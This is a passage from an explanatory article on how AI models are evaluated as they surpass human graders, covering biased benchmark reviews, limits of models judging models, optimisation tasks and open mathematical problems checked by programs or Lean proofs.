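The rise in scores is convincing, but the new ranking, with GPT-5.6 Sol first on both benchmarks, is not, because the review favoured that model. On PHYBench, UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and HLE-Physics, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They therefore removed faulty questions that had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but not those that had lowered only other models' scores. Its new lead on PHYBench is also just 0.3 points on 87 questions.

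Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI similarly corrected 135 FrontierMath problems in June and removed 12, after which every model's score rose and the rankings stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 now scores about 88 percent on Tier 4, whose problems can take experts weeks. GPT-5 Pro had solved 13 percent in an earlier comparison, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

### Models that judge other models

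An essay or a research report has no answer key, so a person or another model has to grade it. Writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls this an "existential" problem for benchmarks, because models are becoming better than the people who evaluate them, and other models are biased judges.

A judge that is weaker than the systems it scores can even reverse their order. Suppose the judge is a model whose answers serve as the key for 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of those answers are right. System A is right on the same 80 questions and 10 others, while system B is right on the same 80 and 15 others. A scores 90 because it matches the key on those 80 questions and on the 10 that both it and the judge get wrong. B shares only 5 of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 85 and ranks below A even though it answers more questions correctly.

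In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that this reversal always happens on two-answer questions when every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Real systems don't meet that condition exactly. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU as the answer key, 79 percent of which were correct, the order of the ten best models changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

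The standard correction uses a small sample of answers that people have also graded. Suppose a judge accepts 84 percent of a model's 10,000 answers. On 200 of those answers, the judge's acceptance rate is 6 percentage points higher than people's, so the corrected score is 78 percent. Having the judge grade another 10,000 answers would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the 200 answers that people graded.

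Dorner and colleagues calculated how many human labels such a correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores, even the best unbiased correction can make each human label worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge grades the model's answers correctly no more often than the model answers correctly. Each human label is then worth at most two, so the judge saves at most half of them.

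The reason is that a good model makes few mistakes, and a judge that is no better makes at least as many. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge with 90 percent accuracy might reject all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. ρ² is then 0.44, and 556 human labels combined with the judge are as useful as 1,000 labels alone. If the judge instead rejects five good answers and accepts five bad ones, ρ² is only 0.20, and about 800 labels are needed. The judge agrees with people 90 percent of the time in both cases, so a high agreement rate alone does not show how useful a judge will be.

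In tests on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the saving from accept-or-reject verdicts was less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

A weaker model may still be able to grade a stronger one, because the theorem's limit depends on how the judge's accuracy at grading compares with the model's accuracy at the task, and grading is often much easier. If a judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes in grading as the model makes in answering, the limit rises from 2 to 20. A small model that can run a program and compare its output with the specification might reach that accuracy without being able to write the program. The theorem also concerns the number of labels needed for an unbiased estimate of each model's score. Ranking the models may need fewer, because a judge's strictness cancels out if it is the same for every system.

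Choosing a strong judge does not remove the problem either, since a strong model may still favour its own answers. The theorem also applies to human graders. If online workers' grades are less accurate than the tested model's answers, those grades can replace at most half of the expert labels.

Random judging mistakes do little harm to a ranking. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped its judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreement and at higher rates, and the average correlation between the old and new rankings stayed between 0.933 and 0.975. The simulations can't rule out a bias toward particular models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a cheap judge usually cost less than paying for a leading one when the goal was to pick out the best few systems. But the leading judge found all of the best systems for about 42 cents, so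 it was worth the price for anyone who needed to find them all.

### Replacing the old recipe

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the recipe that designers of reasoning benchmarks used to follow. The tasks were text-only, easy to grade, and doable within several hours by human experts, who outperformed AI on them. The essay argues that this recipe no longer works and recommends giving up at least one of these features.

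Benchmark designers can go beyond text-only tests by adding images. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the instructions each part first appears. The best models scored about 40 percent, and people can probably do the task in well under half an hour. Because people still outperform models on this test, it only postpones the problem of testing systems that outperform people.

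Longer tasks may stay useful longer if designers can keep making them harder. On the podcast, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI described MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and experiments on a working copy, without seeing the source code. The original program provides the correct output for any input, so nobody has to write an answer key. Models had already rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an engineer several weeks, but had not finished the hardest ones, at around 100,000 lines. Some programs are hundreds of times larger, so harder versions are possible.

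For tasks that are hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using the procedures people already use to judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same rules as the students' solutions. Burnham proposes short-story competitions and peer review at scientific conferences as further tests. There are few such judges, and they must be able to recognise the winning entry, though they needn't be able to write it.

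### Tasks without a known top score

Finally, Epoch AI suggests setting tasks beyond what human experts can do. Some of these are optimisation problems, in which a solution can always be a little better. ALE-Bench tests how well AI systems write solvers for problems with many constraints, AlgoTune tests how much they can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench tests how well they can improve another AI model by training it further.

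Suppose an expert cuts a program's running time from 60 seconds to 15, and two AI systems cut it to 12 and 10. Both systems outperform the expert, and the test still shows which is faster. Grading requires only a clock and a check that the output is correct.

A task may have an unknown top score. If no program could do the job in less than 9.9 seconds, the better system would already have reached the limit without anyone knowing. Combining results from several programs also requires choosing a scale, which can change how systems compare. Suppose system X makes one program 100 times faster and leaves a second unchanged, while Y makes both 10 times faster. X's arithmetic mean speed-up is 50.5 and Y's is 10, but the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two speed-ups) is 10 for both.

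### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

Researchers can also test AI on problems that nobody has solved, if a solution is easier to check than to find. One example is finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows and columns that contains only 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians had long failed to find one, but a computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. In August 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

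The matrix was one of the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, which had grown to 50 by July 2026. Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed solutions, but in July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so a perfect system might score from 60 to 90 percent.

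Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which a program of this kind can't check. The proof assistant Lean can check one if someone writes every step in its formal language. In October 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, and 42 percent of the results have complete Lean proofs. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page, their Lean proof passed its check in under 48 hours.

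A grader doesn't have to be stronger than the system it grades. The clearest example is formal proof. Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though it couldn't find one itself and nobody could write an answer key beforehand. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but that is far easier than proving it.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. One such result is enough to support that absolute claim, but it ranks systems poorly. A single problem can only divide systems into those that have solved it and those that haven't, and even that comparison is unfair unless all of them have tried it under equal conditions.

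GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, was the first to solve one of Epoch AI's open problems, but AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also solved it once Epoch AI ran models in a common set-up. Anyone who had ranked the models by the first announcement would have inferred a difference in ability, when the only difference may have been which models had been tried on the problem.

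Companies' announcements usually leave out information needed for a comparison. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the costs, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier work are often unclear. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, adds that different models rarely attempt the same problems. Their benchmark fixes most of this. Bloom, who runs a website about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help.

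GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. The other four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. The test therefore can't rank those four, although each is far better at mathematics than most people. Astra's two-problem lead over each of them is also weak evidence that it is better, because two flips of a fair coin land the same way half the time.

Further attempts show that Astra's two successes weren't luck. It resolved one of the conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. But the other models had only one attempt at each conjecture, and a model with a 50% chance of resolving each would fail at both a quarter of the time. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved three more conjectures, including one that Erdős posed in 1931. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the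 benchmark run. How well a model does on open problems therefore depends heavily on the budget.

An open problem also stops being a fair test soon after someone solves it, because later models may train on the solution. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that none of the models it had evaluated had training data recent enough to include a solution to any of the Erdős problems. Once that changes, Adamczewski and Bloom plan to drop the affected conjectures and compare all models on those that remain, so the test will shrink each time.
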